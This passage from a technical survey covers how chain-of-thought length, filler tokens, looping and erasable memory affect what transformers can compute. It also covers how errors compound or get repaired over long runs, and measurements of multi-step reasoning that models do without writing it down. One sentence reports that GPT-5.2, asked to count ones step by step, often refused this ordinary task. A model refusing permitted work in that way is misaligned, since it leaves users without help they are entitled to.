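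They also tested the idea by training small transformers from scratch on four tasks. The networks used vectors of 512 numbers and eight attention heads, and trained for up to a million updates with 64 new examples each. The researchers varied the number of layers and compared three kinds of training. Some networks learned only from the final answer, and others learned to write out the partial results before answering. A third group had to predict the same partial results at positions in the input, but couldn't read them back. This group got the extra information without the extra depth, which helps show which of the two explains why a chain of thought helps.

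On composing rearrangements of five objects, networks that couldn't read back their results mostly scored about 20%, the score expected from guessing one of five numbers. Only networks that wrote a chain did well. On repeated squaring (start with a number, square it, keep the remainder after division by a prime, and repeat), a single layer was enough with a chain. A chain also helped a lot with evaluating random circuits, especially for networks with few layers. On addition modulo 7, which is in TC0, shallow networks could manage moderate lengths without a chain if they had the partial results as training labels, but a chain still worked better on long inputs.

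The pattern fits the theory, but the evidence is weaker for some tasks than others. Cryptographers believe repeated squaring is inherently serial when the modulus is a product of two large secret primes. In these experiments, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, the modulus was a prime *p* below 1,000. That allows a well-known shortcut, because *n* squarings raise the number to the power 2^*n*, and this exponent can first be reduced modulo *p* − 1. The networks without a chain may not have found the shortcut. The rearrangement result doesn't hold for all transformers, because the networks that Li, Guo and Andreas trained in 2025 learned to compose rearrangements internally from similar labels.

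### Problems that need long chains

The constructions so far show that a certain number of tokens is enough. It is harder to prove that fewer won't do. Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, managed it for transformers in which each attention head reads only one position:

| Problem | The chain must grow at least like | A chain that works |
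|---|---|---|
| Parity of *n* bits | *n* | *n* |
| Multiplying two *n*-digit binary numbers | *n* | *n* log *n* |
| Median of *n* numbers | *n* | *n* |
| Path in a directed graph with *E* links and *V* points | *E* log *V* | *E* log *V* |

These results don't rely on unproven conjectures. Even if a head reads only one position at a time, which position it reads can depend on the entire input, so it doesn't always need *n* steps to process *n* bits. For example, a single head can decide whether all the bits are 1 without a chain of thought, by reading a 0 if there is one.

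The proof fixes some input symbols to draw the attention heads away from the rest. It strengthens Hahn's 2020 result by showing that, after a small share of the input is fixed, every value inside the network depends on at most *c* of the remaining symbols, where *c* is a constant. Fixing at most *c* × *H* × *L* more symbols then determines the next written token, where *H* is the number of heads per layer and *L* the number of layers. A chain of *T* tokens therefore requires fixing at most *c* × *H* × *L* × *T* more symbols. If *T* grows more slowly than the input length *n*, most of the input is still free once the chain and the answer are determined. The model therefore can't compute parity with such a chain, because flipping any free bit changes the correct answer.

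For a problem that a finite automaton can solve, a hard-attention transformer either needs no chain of thought, because the problem is in AC0, or needs one that grows in proportion to the input. The two-cup and five-cup games both need a chain that grows this way.

As with the proofs about a single pass, the constants make the bound weak for large models. A model with 80 layers and 64 heads per layer has *H* × *L* = 5,120, so even if *c* were 1, the bound would require only about one token for every 5,000 input bits. Amiri and colleagues' trained networks needed far more. On parity problems of up to 500 bits, they could skip steps only if the chain kept about every third partial result.

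The hard-attention assumption also matters a great deal, because soft attention can in principle compute parity with no chain. For five cups with soft attention and logarithmic precision, the known results imply only that the chain must grow faster than log *n*, and only if TC0 ≠ NC1. The chain can then be somewhat shorter than the list of swaps. Five cups allow ten swaps, so there are a million possible sequences of six swaps. A network that stores the effect of each sequence in a table can write one token for every six swaps. For a list of a million swaps, the table has no more entries than the list, and the chain is six times shorter than the list. Longer lists allow longer blocks of swaps per token, but the saving grows only slowly.

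*Reasoning About Reasoning* (Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues, 2026) models the bottleneck differently. It cuts the text at an arbitrary point and assumes that when the AI model produces its next token, only a few bits of summary and a few individually chosen tokens can cross from the left side to the right. Parity is then easy, because only one bit (odd or even so far) has to cross. But three other problems need chains of reasoning that grow at least in proportion to the input: deciding whether a string has more ones than zeros, finding two numbers that combine with a given third to make a multiple of some modulus, and finding a path in a graph. Following *k* links in a chain of pointers needs only *k* tokens, however long the list of pointers is.

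The two theories give the same result for graphs but different results for parity. Amiri and colleagues' argument also gives a linear bound for the majority problem, since fixing a tenth of the bits never determines the majority. Yet one soft-attention head with enough precision can solve majority without any chain of thought by averaging the bits. So these bounds describe models with limited attention, and how far they apply to real models is an empirical question.

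Tomlinson and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on inputs of 5 to 101 items, with 500 examples at each size. With reasoning switched off, accuracy quickly fell to chance on all three problems. With reasoning on, it was almost perfect, and the number of reasoning tokens grew roughly linearly with input size. In a separate test with visible reasoning, the model recovered only part of its accuracy on the graph and number-matching problems when limited to 50 or 100 words, but 200 words were enough for nearly perfect results at the largest size. This suggests that the model's usual chains are longer than necessary, but also that any fixed limit would fail on long enough inputs. The experiment can't rule out that shorter chains would work, because the model may not have learned a shorter method.

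### Filler tokens, loops and hidden vectors

Written reasoning is slow because the model must generate tokens one at a time. One alternative is to add blank filler tokens, or padding, after the input. They carry no information, but they give the network more positions to compute with, which it can process in parallel. In *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) proved that a fixed-depth transformer with polynomially many filler tokens can solve exactly the problems in TC0.

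Suppose a model must decide whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. Given one filler token for each combination of three positions, the model can check each combination at its own token, then use a final round of attention to detect whether any check succeeded. A list of 100 numbers requires a million filler tokens but only a few layers. Fillers therefore add width without adding depth, and the TC0 limit on a single pass still applies.

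Filler tokens help even less under hard attention. Amiri and colleagues proved that computing the parity of an input of length *n* would then require more filler tokens than any polynomial in *n*, although a written chain of *n* tokens is enough.

Looping, the repetition of a block of layers, adds the missing depth. In Merrill and Sabharwal's analysis, a transformer that is padded with fillers and loops about (log *n*)^*d* times solves exactly the problems in TC^*d*, the class for threshold circuits of that depth. Together, these classes make up NC, the problems that many processors working in parallel can solve in a time that grows like a power of log *n*. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (Svete, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) found that these results hardly depend on the type of attention or the size of the vectors. They do depend on precision. With a fixed number of bits, the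 transformers solve the problems in AC^*d* instead of TC^*d*, the corresponding class for circuits without threshold gates. The survey *Looped Transformers* (2026) likewise describes padding as workspace and looping as sequential depth.

A third option, continuous latent reasoning, feeds the model's final vector back into the network without turning it into a token. Its serial depth grows with the number of passes, as in written reasoning. If the numbers in the vector have logarithmic precision, a computer can simulate polynomially many passes in polynomial time, so latent reasoning of polynomial length can't solve problems outside P either. But each pass can carry forward thousands of times more bits than a token. The argument that logarithmic chains are nearly useless also doesn't apply, because there are too many possible sequences of vectors for a circuit to try them all. A few latent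 steps might therefore do more than the same number of written ones.

| Method | Amount | What it can solve |
|---|---|---|
| Filler tokens | Polynomial | Exactly TC0 |
| Filler tokens and looped layers | A power of log *n* loops | Exactly NC |
| Written chain of thought | Polynomial | Exactly P |
| Latent vectors fed back | Polynomial | Nothing beyond P |

If problems such as Rule 110 are inherently serial, meaning outside NC, a model can't solve them with fillers and a few loops. It would need a number of written tokens, latent passes or loops that grows faster than any power of log *n*.

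### Running out of memory

A chain of thought uses space as well as time. In the log-keeping construction, a Turing machine that runs for a million steps fills a million tokens, even if it uses only a thousand cells of tape. Real models have a context window, the maximum amount of text they can take in, and a run that never erases anything has to stop when the window is full. Claude Sonnet 5.5 used about 28 tokens per swap in Lee's tests, and at that rate a million-token window would be full after about 36,000 swaps.

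If the system can erase text, it can continue much longer. In *PENCIL*, Yang, Srebro and colleagues (2025) trained models to write one marker when they begin a subproblem, another before its answer and a third after it. A simple program then deletes the working and the markers and keeps only the answer. Subproblems can contain further subproblems, like nested function calls. Yang and colleagues proved that a transformer with this rule can simulate a Turing machine that takes *T* steps and uses *S* memory cells. The transformer writes a number of tokens proportional to *T*, and its text never grows longer than a fixed multiple of *S*.

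Erasing made the longest text much shorter on logic problems that require trying many combinations. For formulas with ten variables, it fell from 13,804 tokens to 2,507 on the satisfiability problem SAT, and from 151,661 to 649 on a harder version with "for all" and "there exists". On SAT problems of that size, accuracy was 100% with erasing and 50% with an ordinary chain, which was no better than answering directly. A model with only 25 million parameters and a window of 2,048 tokens also solved 97% of instances of Einstein's puzzle, in which the solver works out who lives in which of five houses.

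Erasing doesn't remove the limit on memory. A million tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 hold about two megabytes, and a system with no other storage can't solve a problem that needs more than that at once. Solving such a problem requires external storage, such as files, or separate calls to the model that each have their own context. Yang, Srebro and Li (2026), in *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, proved that any computable problem can be divided into recursive calls that each need exponentially less context than one continuous chain. No single-sequence method can match this, even one that regularly summarises its earlier work.

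Rule 110 shows how so little context can be enough. Each cell's value depends only on three cells in the row above, so a call to compute one cell can make three further calls, each specifying only a row number and a position. This simple version is slow, because the number of calls triples with every row unless the system stores the results.

### What training finds

Merrill and Sabharwal point out that their impossibility results also apply to trained models, but that their constructions don't show training will find the right weights.

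Parity shows how large the gap can be. Amiri and colleagues explain it through sensitivity, the number of single-bit changes to an input that would change the answer. For parity this number is *n*, the highest possible. A 2024 study by Hahn and Rofin showed that transformers can represent such functions only with weights so finely tuned that a slight change causes large errors, and training rarely finds such weights for long inputs. A chain of thought largely removes this problem, since each partial result depends only on the previous one and one new bit. This also explains why written reasoning helps with problems in TC0, where the circuit proofs give no reason to expect it. In multiplication, for example, the middle digits of the product are the most sensitive, and a small transformer trained to multiply without a chain got those digits wrong most often.

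Partial results can also help a model discover what the task is. Suppose the answer is the parity of an unknown subset of 50 bits. There are about 10¹⁵ possible subsets, and a learner that sees only final answers gets almost no hint of which subset is right until it has nearly found the right one. Amiri and colleagues review several earlier papers that proved that supplying intermediate steps during training helps in such cases.

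But Li and colleagues, like Amiri and colleagues, wrote the correct chain of steps for every training example in their experiments. A model that has to invent its own procedure faces a harder problem. Even a model that can carry out a procedure may not use it. When Tomlinson and colleagues switched off GPT-5.2's internal reasoning and told it to count the ones in a string step by step, it often refused or gave a wrong total without working through the steps.

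A learned procedure may also fail on inputs longer than those in training. Merrill and Sabharwal's automaton works at every length by construction, but Li and colleagues trained their networks separately for each length, so their results don't show whether a learned method works on longer inputs. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) addresses this question with a proof that tracks how attention shifts during training towards the two things each step needs, the relevant instruction and the previous answer. Results of this kind concern simplified networks and artificial tasks, and nothing comparable exists for a large model that learns from ordinary text and has to choose its own steps.

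## The mathematics of errors that build up, and of errors that get repaired

A model that has learned a correct procedure can still make mistakes when carrying it out. How much a mistake matters depends on whether it is later corrected. In the simplest mathematical model, a single mistake makes the whole run fail.

If every step has the same step accuracy *p* and mistakes are independent, *t* steps are all correct with probability *p*^*t*. The horizon length at a success level *s* is the value of *t* at which *p*^*t* = *s*, so *t* = ln *s* / ln *p*. Sinha and colleagues use this formula only for intuition, since real models don't have constant accuracy and may correct themselves.

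| Step accuracy | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 99% success | Chance of 1,000 correct steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 69 | 1 | 0.004% |
| 0.999 | 693 | 10 | 37% |
| 0.9999 | 6,931 | 100 | 90% |

A model that gets 99% of steps right has only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of completing 1,000 steps without a mistake. Whatever the step accuracy, raising the required success rate from 50% to 99% makes the horizon about 69 times shorter.

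When errors are rare, the 50% horizon is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the horizon. Extending the horizon from one step to two requires raising step accuracy from 50% to 71%, but extending it from 32 steps to 64 requires only a rise from 97.9% to 98.9%, which a short test would hardly detect. Sinha and colleagues conclude that progress can look slow on short benchmarks while the length of task a model can complete grows exponentially.

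The formula doesn't set a maximum number of steps. For any number of steps and any target success rate below 100%, some per-step accuracy below 100% is high enough to reach it. Showing that a limit exists would require a separate argument that errors can't become rare enough.

### LeCun's argument

Yann LeCun, a computer scientist then at Meta, used the formula to argue against the autoregressive design of current language models, which generate each token from the ones before it. In his Harvard lecture *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024), *e* is the probability that a token takes the text outside the set of correct answers, so an answer of *n* tokens is correct with probability (1 − *e*)^*n*. On his slide, LeCun calls autoregressive models "doomed" and the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

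In an interview, Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, LeCun called the independence of errors "a very strong assumption". Fridman asked whether the large amount of true text in the training data might pull a model back towards the truth. LeCun thought not, because training can cover only a tiny fraction of possible prompts. He prefers a redesign that would search for a good answer in an abstract representation before turning it into text.

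The algebra is correct, so the dispute is about *e*. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026) lists three assumptions behind the formula: *e* is the same at every position, errors are independent, and a model never recovers from one. On Lee's 1,000-swap lists, Claude Sonnet 5.5 typically wrote about 28,000 tokens and was right every time. For the formula to give even a 50% chance of a correct answer at that length, *e* would have to be about 1 in 40,000. So either tokens that ruin an answer are extremely rare, or the formula is the wrong model.

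### What counts as an error

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, formalize the argument by assuming there is exactly one correct response, which the model has to reproduce token by token. This is reasonable for copying a phone number, but most questions have many acceptable answers and far more acceptable chains of thought. In the forum discussion *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed*, one participant objects that text can be unlike anything in the training data and still be coherent and true.

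How often a model leaves LeCun's set of correct answers depends on what the set contains. Suppose only the final answer counts, and a model tracking the ball writes "after swap 5, cup 2" when the ball is under cup 3. It hasn't left the set, because the model can still write "no, that should be cup 3" and end correctly. Leaving the set is permanent by definition, but on this reading very few tokens cause it. They include a wrong final answer, an irreversible action such as sending an email, and the token that uses up the budget.

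If *e* counts ordinary mistakes instead, it is larger, but a model may be able to fix them. The argument works only if the errors are both common and permanent. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) explicitly assumes permanence in its bound, which measures the output's distance from a reference text and does not allow later tokens to reduce that distance. This assumption suits exact transcription better than reasoning, where a correction brings the text closer to a right answer.

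### Errors that are unequal or related

*Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) divides a text of *n* tokens into *k* key tokens, which depend on distant context or general knowledge, and the rest, which local grammar and the surrounding text nearly determine. The chance of a correct text is then (1 − *e*_key)^*k* × (1 − *e*_non)^(*n* − *k*), where *e*_key and *e*_non are the error rates per token for the two groups and *e*_non is close to zero. If *k* grows like the logarithm of *n*, reliability falls only as a power of *n*. If *k* stops growing, because even a long argument needs a limited number of decisions, reliability stops falling too.

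The evidence that *k* grows slowly is weak. Arbuzov and colleagues cite a finding that about 9% of tokens in natural text depend noticeably on distant context. But a fixed 9% would make *k* grow in proportion to *n*, so the decay would still be exponential, though about eleven times slower. With a 1% error rate on key tokens and no errors elsewhere, the 50% horizon would be about 770 tokens instead of 69. Arbuzov and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody has measured *k* and both error rates on a single benchmark. In the shell game, every swap that moves the ball is a key decision, and the number of these swaps grows with the length of the list.

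A task devised by Bachmann and Nagarajan is an extreme case of error rates that differ between steps. Several paths lead out from a central point, and the model has to write down the one that reaches a given goal. The first step requires looking ahead to see where each path ends, and networks trained on next-token prediction failed to learn it. They easily learned the later steps, because each point after the first step has only one possible continuation. A model that guesses among five paths and then follows the links perfectly is right 20% of the time, however long the paths are.

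Errors can also cluster in certain tasks. Suppose a model makes no mistakes on half of its tasks and gets 2% of steps wrong on the other half. Its average error rate is 1%, but it completes half of all 1,000-step runs without error, compared with 0.004% if every task had a 1% rate. Dependence between errors can also make long runs less likely to succeed. In *LongProc* (2025) and *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025), accuracy mostly fell faster with length than a constant error rate would predict.

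### A model with repair

To allow for recovery, suppose a run is either in a correct state or in error. At each step a correct state goes wrong with probability *e*, and the model fixes a wrong one with probability *r*. If *x* is the current chance of being in error, the chance after the next step is (1 − *x*)*e* + *x*(1 − *r*). The chance stops changing when as many runs go wrong as recover, so that (1 − *x*)*e* = *xr*, which gives *x* = *e*/(*e* + *r*), a value that doesn't depend on the length of the run.

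With *e* = 0.01 and *r* = 0.2, the share of time in error settles at 0.01/0.21, or about 5%, and it gets there within about 20 steps:

| Steps | No mistakes so far | Correct at the end, with repair |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 96% |
| 100 | 37% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 95% |

Both columns describe the same process. A typical 1,000-step run contains nine or ten separate mistakes, each lasting about five steps, so a run is almost never flawless. If only the final state matters, 95% of runs succeed. Miranda suggests testing a two-state model of this kind against (1 − *e*)^*n* on systems that combine a language model with a program that checks its output, but the post reports no results.

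The value of *r* depends on what information is still available, because a model can repair a mistake only if that information contains the right answer or lets the model work it out again. In the shell game, the list of swaps stays in the context, so the model can retrace the ball's path. If the list disappeared as the game went on, "cup 2" would look as plausible as "cup 3", and *r* would be close to zero.

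Repair has two other weaknesses. First, a model that checks its work may also change correct states to wrong ones. If it does this on 5% of steps, *e* rises to 0.06 and the share of time in error to 23%. Second, some mistakes can't be repaired. If one mistake in a hundred is of this kind, a fatal error occurs about once in 10,000 steps. The chance of success then decays exponentially again, reaching 50% at about 7,000 steps, which is still a hundred times longer than the 69 steps of the model without repair. Repair removes the limit on length only if the model can fix every kind of mistake it makes.

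### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

Engineers faced a similar problem with early computers. In lectures given in 1952 and published in 1956, the mathematician John von Neumann showed that a circuit can compute reliably even if each of its gates sometimes gives the wrong output, provided the gates err rarely enough and there are enough of them.

Von Neumann replaced each wire with a bundle of wires that should all carry the same bit. After each operation, a restoring stage takes the wires in random groups of three and outputs the majority value of each group. If a share *x* of the wires is wrong, a group of three has a wrong majority with probability 3*x*² − 2*x*³. If the majority gates themselves fail 1% of the time, the new share of wrong wires is 0.01 + 0.98 × (3*x*² − 2*x*³). If 10% of a bundle's wires are wrong, successive restoring stages reduce that share to 3.7%, then 1.4%,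 then 1.1%. The share never reaches zero, because the last gates can always fail, but it doesn't grow with the number of stages.

If majority gates fail more than one time in six, errors build up faster than restoring can remove them, and the bundle drifts towards having half its wires wrong. Below this threshold, a bundle can still fail by chance, but the risk falls exponentially as wires are added. Later theorists showed that a circuit of *S* gates needs only about log *S* times as many gates to become reliable. So a fixed error rate per part doesn't by itself limit how long a computation can be.

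It is less clear how far this carries over to language models. The proof assumes that gates fail independently, but copies of one model share their training and can make the same mistake. Arbuzov and colleagues point out that voting between samples helps with errors that vary from one sample to the next, but not when the model lacks the relevant knowledge.

### Learning from demonstrations

In their first stage of training, language models learn to predict each token of existing text from the tokens before it in that text. When they generate text, they predict from their own earlier tokens, including any mistakes. Researchers in imitation learning, where a system learns to act by copying an expert, were studying this mismatch before modern language models existed.

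Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that when a model learns by imitating good examples, its expected total error can grow with the square of the run's length. A self-driving car trained only on good driving may not have learned how to recover once it has drifted towards the edge of the road. Suppose it errs on 0.1% of steps in normal conditions and, after its first error, gets every remaining step wrong. Over 100 steps, it would average about five mistakes, compared with 0.1 if it recovered immediately each time. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) found that errors also accumulate with length in generated text, and that perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, largely fails to capture this.

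Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, proved that the growth with length isn't inherent to learning from demonstrations. The result applies to learners trained with the logarithmic loss, the usual training objective for language models. If the expert is deterministic and its policy is among the |Π| policies the learner can choose from, then with probability at least 1 − *δ*, the learner's expected reward falls short of the expert's by at most 8*R* × ln(2|Π|/*δ*)/*n*, where *n* is the number of demonstrations and *R* is the largest total reward for a run. With a million possible policies and 10,000 demonstrations, the shortfall is at most about 1.5% of *R* with 99% confidence, whether a run has 10 steps or 10,000.

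The proof uses the chance that the learner and the expert disagree anywhere in a run, instead of averaging over steps. Longer demonstrations contain more steps where a wrong policy can differ from the expert, which makes it easier to rule out, so the error per step falls as the runs get longer. In the simple formula, *p* rises with *t*. This requires the same policy to apply at every step, as in a transformer, which uses the same weights for every token. In the paper's experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer runs didn't increase the learner's shortfall. Results from simplified experiments on text generation were more mixed but mostly agreed. The guarantee is for runs as long as the demonstrations, so it doesn't cover a model that has to continue for much longer than anything in its training.

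It also requires that the learner can represent the expert exactly. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) showed that without this condition, next-token prediction can produce a model whose error grows in proportion to length, even when the learner could have chosen one whose error doesn't grow. The same is true of any training objective that adds up a separate loss for each token. A different method avoids this growth in principle but takes too much computation to be practical. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can avoid it entirely for one simple class of models.

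The limits on a forward pass may affect reliability here. Authors often leave out their intermediate work, so a model that learns from their text may have to predict in one pass a result that took them many steps. If the pass is too shallow to compute that result, the model can't represent the expert, and Foster and colleagues' guarantee no longer applies.

Training on the learner's own mistakes is part of the remedy. Foster and colleagues review earlier algorithms in which a learner acts and an expert then says what to do in the situations the learner reached. If a single bad action lowers performance by only a fixed amount when the expert takes over afterwards, the total loss in performance grows in proportion to length instead of its square. They call this condition recoverability, and it plays a similar role to *r* in the repair model.

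### Longer chains or harder steps

So far the number of steps has been fixed, but a model that writes out its reasoning can choose how finely to divide a problem. Small steps are easier to get right, but there are more of them. Suppose a problem takes 1,000 basic operations and the model performs *m* of them in each written step. Each step has a 0.1% chance of a copying or reading error, however small it is, plus a chance of 0.001% × *m*² that the model makes a mistake by doing too much at once:

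| Operations per step | Steps | Error per step | Chance of a flawless run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.101% | 36% |
| 10 | 100 | 0.2% | 82% |
| 100 | 10 | 10.1% | 34% |

The best step size is 10 operations, where the two sources of error are equal. A model that can do more at once without making mistakes should take larger steps and write a shorter chain, while a problem with more operations needs a longer chain. *When More Is Less* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports this pattern. Accuracy rises and then falls as chains of thought get longer, and the best length increases with task difficulty and decreases with model ability. A longer chain is therefore not always safer, even if each step in it is easier.

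### Is there an intrinsic stability limit?

Liao (2026), in *Intrinsic Stability Limits of Autoregressive Reasoning*, argues that a single continuous chain must eventually fail even on simple tasks. The argument tracks decision advantage, which is 1 if the model's state settles whether some conclusion is true and 0 if the state is no better than a coin toss. Liao assumes that the process is contracting, meaning that each step shrinks the difference between any two distributions of states to at most *η* times its previous size, for some fixed *η* below 1. After *L* steps, the advantage is then at most *η*^*L* times its starting value. If *η* is 0.95, the advantage falls to a tenth of its starting value within 45 steps.

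The derivation is valid, and some processes do behave this way. For example, a player of the two-cup game might remember only the ball's current cup and confuse the cups on 1% of moves. The player's advantage after *L* moves is then 0.98^*L*, which is about 13% after 100 moves and 2% after 200.

But Liao acknowledges that the paper doesn't derive the contraction assumption. The assumption is false for an ordinary language model. The state in Liao's paper includes the accumulated context, and as Rohatgi and colleagues note, each state in autoregressive generation contains all the earlier ones, because generating a token only adds to the text. Two different texts stay different whatever the model appends to them, so *η* is exactly 1 and the bound never shrinks. The question also stays in the text, and Liao's proof measures the advantage using the best possible predictor, which could always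 work out the answer from the question. The assumption becomes more plausible if old text drops out of the context window. A model might also stop making good use of text that is still there, but the theorem as stated doesn't measure that.

Contraction doesn't imply failure either. In the repair model, the difference between a run that starts correct and one that starts in error is multiplied by 0.79 at each step, so it shrinks faster than in Liao's example. It shrinks because both runs end up correct about 95% of the time. The theorem doesn't cover this kind of recovery, because it assumes there is no backtracking, reset or outside information that could remove the accumulated uncertainty.

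Liao's experiments don't fill the gap, because none of them measured *η* in a language model. The synthetic tests didn't involve a language model at all. They used a noisy walk along a line and an agent that searches for one exact sequence of actions. In another test, Gemma 3 4B and GPT-4o explored rooms in a text game. Agents explored more when Liao divided the runs into phases and removed repeated moves within each phase. But Liao also stored the model's choice for each combination of room and available actions and reused it. An agent that returned to a room with the same options would therefore repeat its earlier choice, which could produce loops without any build-up of noise.

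Liao concludes that long reasoning has to consist of short segments, with the system consolidating or compressing its state between them. This design may be good engineering, but the theorem doesn't support the claim that it is necessary. If information about the answer had disappeared from the state, summarising that state couldn't bring it back. A break between segments can restore the lost information only if something new is added there, such as the original question or the result of a check, and a model can use those in a continuous run too.

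## Experiments on reasoning that models do without writing it down

The TC0 bound doesn't predict how many dependent steps a real model can fit into one forward pass, so researchers test this by making a model answer immediately and giving it harder and harder questions. Some use questions that need a known number of look-ups, or hops, each depending on the result of the previous one. Others rank ordinary problems by how long a person needs to solve them.

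Both measures have weaknesses. A model can sometimes answer a two-hop question without making either hop, because the wording gives the answer away or because the question was in its training data. Human solving time works for many more kinds of problem, but people may spend most of that time looking for the right approach and only a little on steps that depend on one another. Experimenters also have to make sure the model isn't writing out reasoning they can't see. They usually switch reasoning off, tell the model to start with the answer, and check how many reasoning tokens the developer's interface reports.

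### Two hops

Early results were mixed. *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, 2024) used prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". To complete this one, the model has to identify the singer as Stevie Wonder and then recall his mother. The study tested whether the indirect description made the model recall Wonder internally, and whether stronger recall led it to make better use of what it knew about him. For some types of relation, more than 80% of prompts showed signs of both steps. On average, though, the evidence was strong only for the first step, and only the first step improved as models got larger.

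To rule out memorised answers, *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni et al., 2024) trained existing models on invented facts, such as that Kevin's favourite programming language is Python. The models could often combine an invented fact with a real one, for example to name the creator of Kevin's favourite programming language. They generally failed to combine two invented facts learned separately, but succeeded if the two facts had appeared together in training or in the prompt.

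This difference must come from how the model learned and stored the facts, because the network has the same number of layers and the question has the same number of hops in each case. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) traced how two-hop answers form across layers, and attributes the failures to a mismatch between the representations in different layers. It proposes a looped network, which keeps those representations aligned by running the same layers repeatedly. Looping likely helps by letting an intermediate answer go back through the layers that store the next fact.

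### Three and four hops

By early 2026 the best models could often manage two hops with real facts. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) built questions around numbers. For example, "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" requires recalling that Tesla died at 86 and that element 86 is radon. A three-hop question might ask for the birth year of the actress who won an Oscar for a film released in the year (1900 + the atomic number of gold). Greenblatt chose facts with no obvious connection and made sure that always giving the most common answer would score less than 5%.

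| Model | Two hops correct | Three hops correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

On four-hop questions, every model did about as badly as guessing. Google doesn't let users switch off Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning, so Greenblatt counted any response that came with reasoning as wrong. There is a small chance that some reasoning went unreported, which would make the Gemini scores too high.

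If each hop had the same chance of success, a model that got 60% of two-hop questions right would get about 46% of three-hop questions and 36% of four-hop questions right. Gemini's accuracy fell much faster, as one would expect if the model had too few layers for the extra hops.

But another of Greenblatt's tests points to a different cause. Claude Opus 4.5, which did worse than Opus 4 on the original questions, received a table of all the possible answers for each hop, so it could look up each result instead of recalling it. When the prompt repeated the question and the tables, the model was always right on two and three hops, and right more than 75% of the time on four. It therefore had enough layers for four dependent look-ups, and on the original questions it mostly struggled to recall one fact from another. Layers could still be part of the problem, because recalling a fact may take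 more of them than finding a matching entry in a table.

Opus 4's two-hop accuracy rose from 31% to 52% when the questions used facts that Greenblatt expected to be better known, although Gemini's fell slightly. Greenblatt also asked models to add up numbers from several unrelated facts, which they can recall in parallel. They did better at this than on questions with the same number of hops, so a question is harder when each fact depends on the previous one, but the gap was smaller than Greenblatt had expected.

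### Time horizons

A model's time horizon is how long humans take to do the tasks that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)* (Greenblatt, 2025) found that Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes on mathematics problems that it had to answer immediately. The horizon of the best models had been doubling every nine months. A language model estimated the human times, so the 3.5-minute figure is less reliable than the trend.

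*Think Fast*, a paper from June 2026, extended the method to a broad suite of tasks. The version that *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* describes has 31 public benchmarks with single-token answers and six that require a longer output. The method fits a curve to each model's results. If *h* is the model's 50% horizon, its chance of solving a problem that takes a person time *t* is

1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*a*),

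where *a* measures how steeply success falls as problems get longer. The fit gives every benchmark equal weight, corrects for guessing, and allows for uncertainty in the human times.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had a horizon of 3.0 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from under one minute to 62 minutes. *Think Fast* used data on models from 2019 to April 2026 to predict that horizons could exceed 7 minutes by 2028, and estimated that they would reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

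### GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra seems to have reached that level within three months. On 7 September 2026, one of the *Think Fast* researchers ran it on the same suite, with an instruction to give the answer as its very first token. The interface reported no hidden reasoning tokens. The scores on the reasoning tasks rose by very different amounts:

| Task | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Chains of up to ten look-ups | 63% | 100% |
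| Causal reasoning | 44% | 100% |
| Sally-Anne (keeping track of who believes what) | 59% | 99% |
| ARC-AGI-1 (finding the rule behind a pattern) | 28% | 92% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (a harder version) | 1% | 55% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% |
| Logic puzzles from Puzzle Baron | 3% | 35% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| KenKen (a number puzzle with arithmetic clues) | 3% | 15% |

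The comparison isn't perfectly controlled. Astra had a different system prompt, which helped stop it from reasoning, and it answered each question once, while GPT-5.5's scores are averages over eight answers per question.

The look-up result is the closest to a direct count of steps. If the entries are in the prompt, ten look-ups made one at a time take about ten rounds of attention, while a doubling method like the one for graph connectivity needs only four. Either method should fit into a network with dozens of layers, so GPT-5.5's failures on the same questions probably weren't caused by having too few layers. Astra made no mistakes at any length, so the test didn't find the length at which Astra fails.

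Astra's overall horizon is much less certain because Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks, which makes the fitted curve almost flat. The fitted value of *a* is 0.276, so Astra would still have a 35% chance of solving a problem ten times as long as its 50% horizon. The fitted horizon is 2.5 hours, but the confidence interval runs from 13 minutes to far beyond the longest task in the suite.

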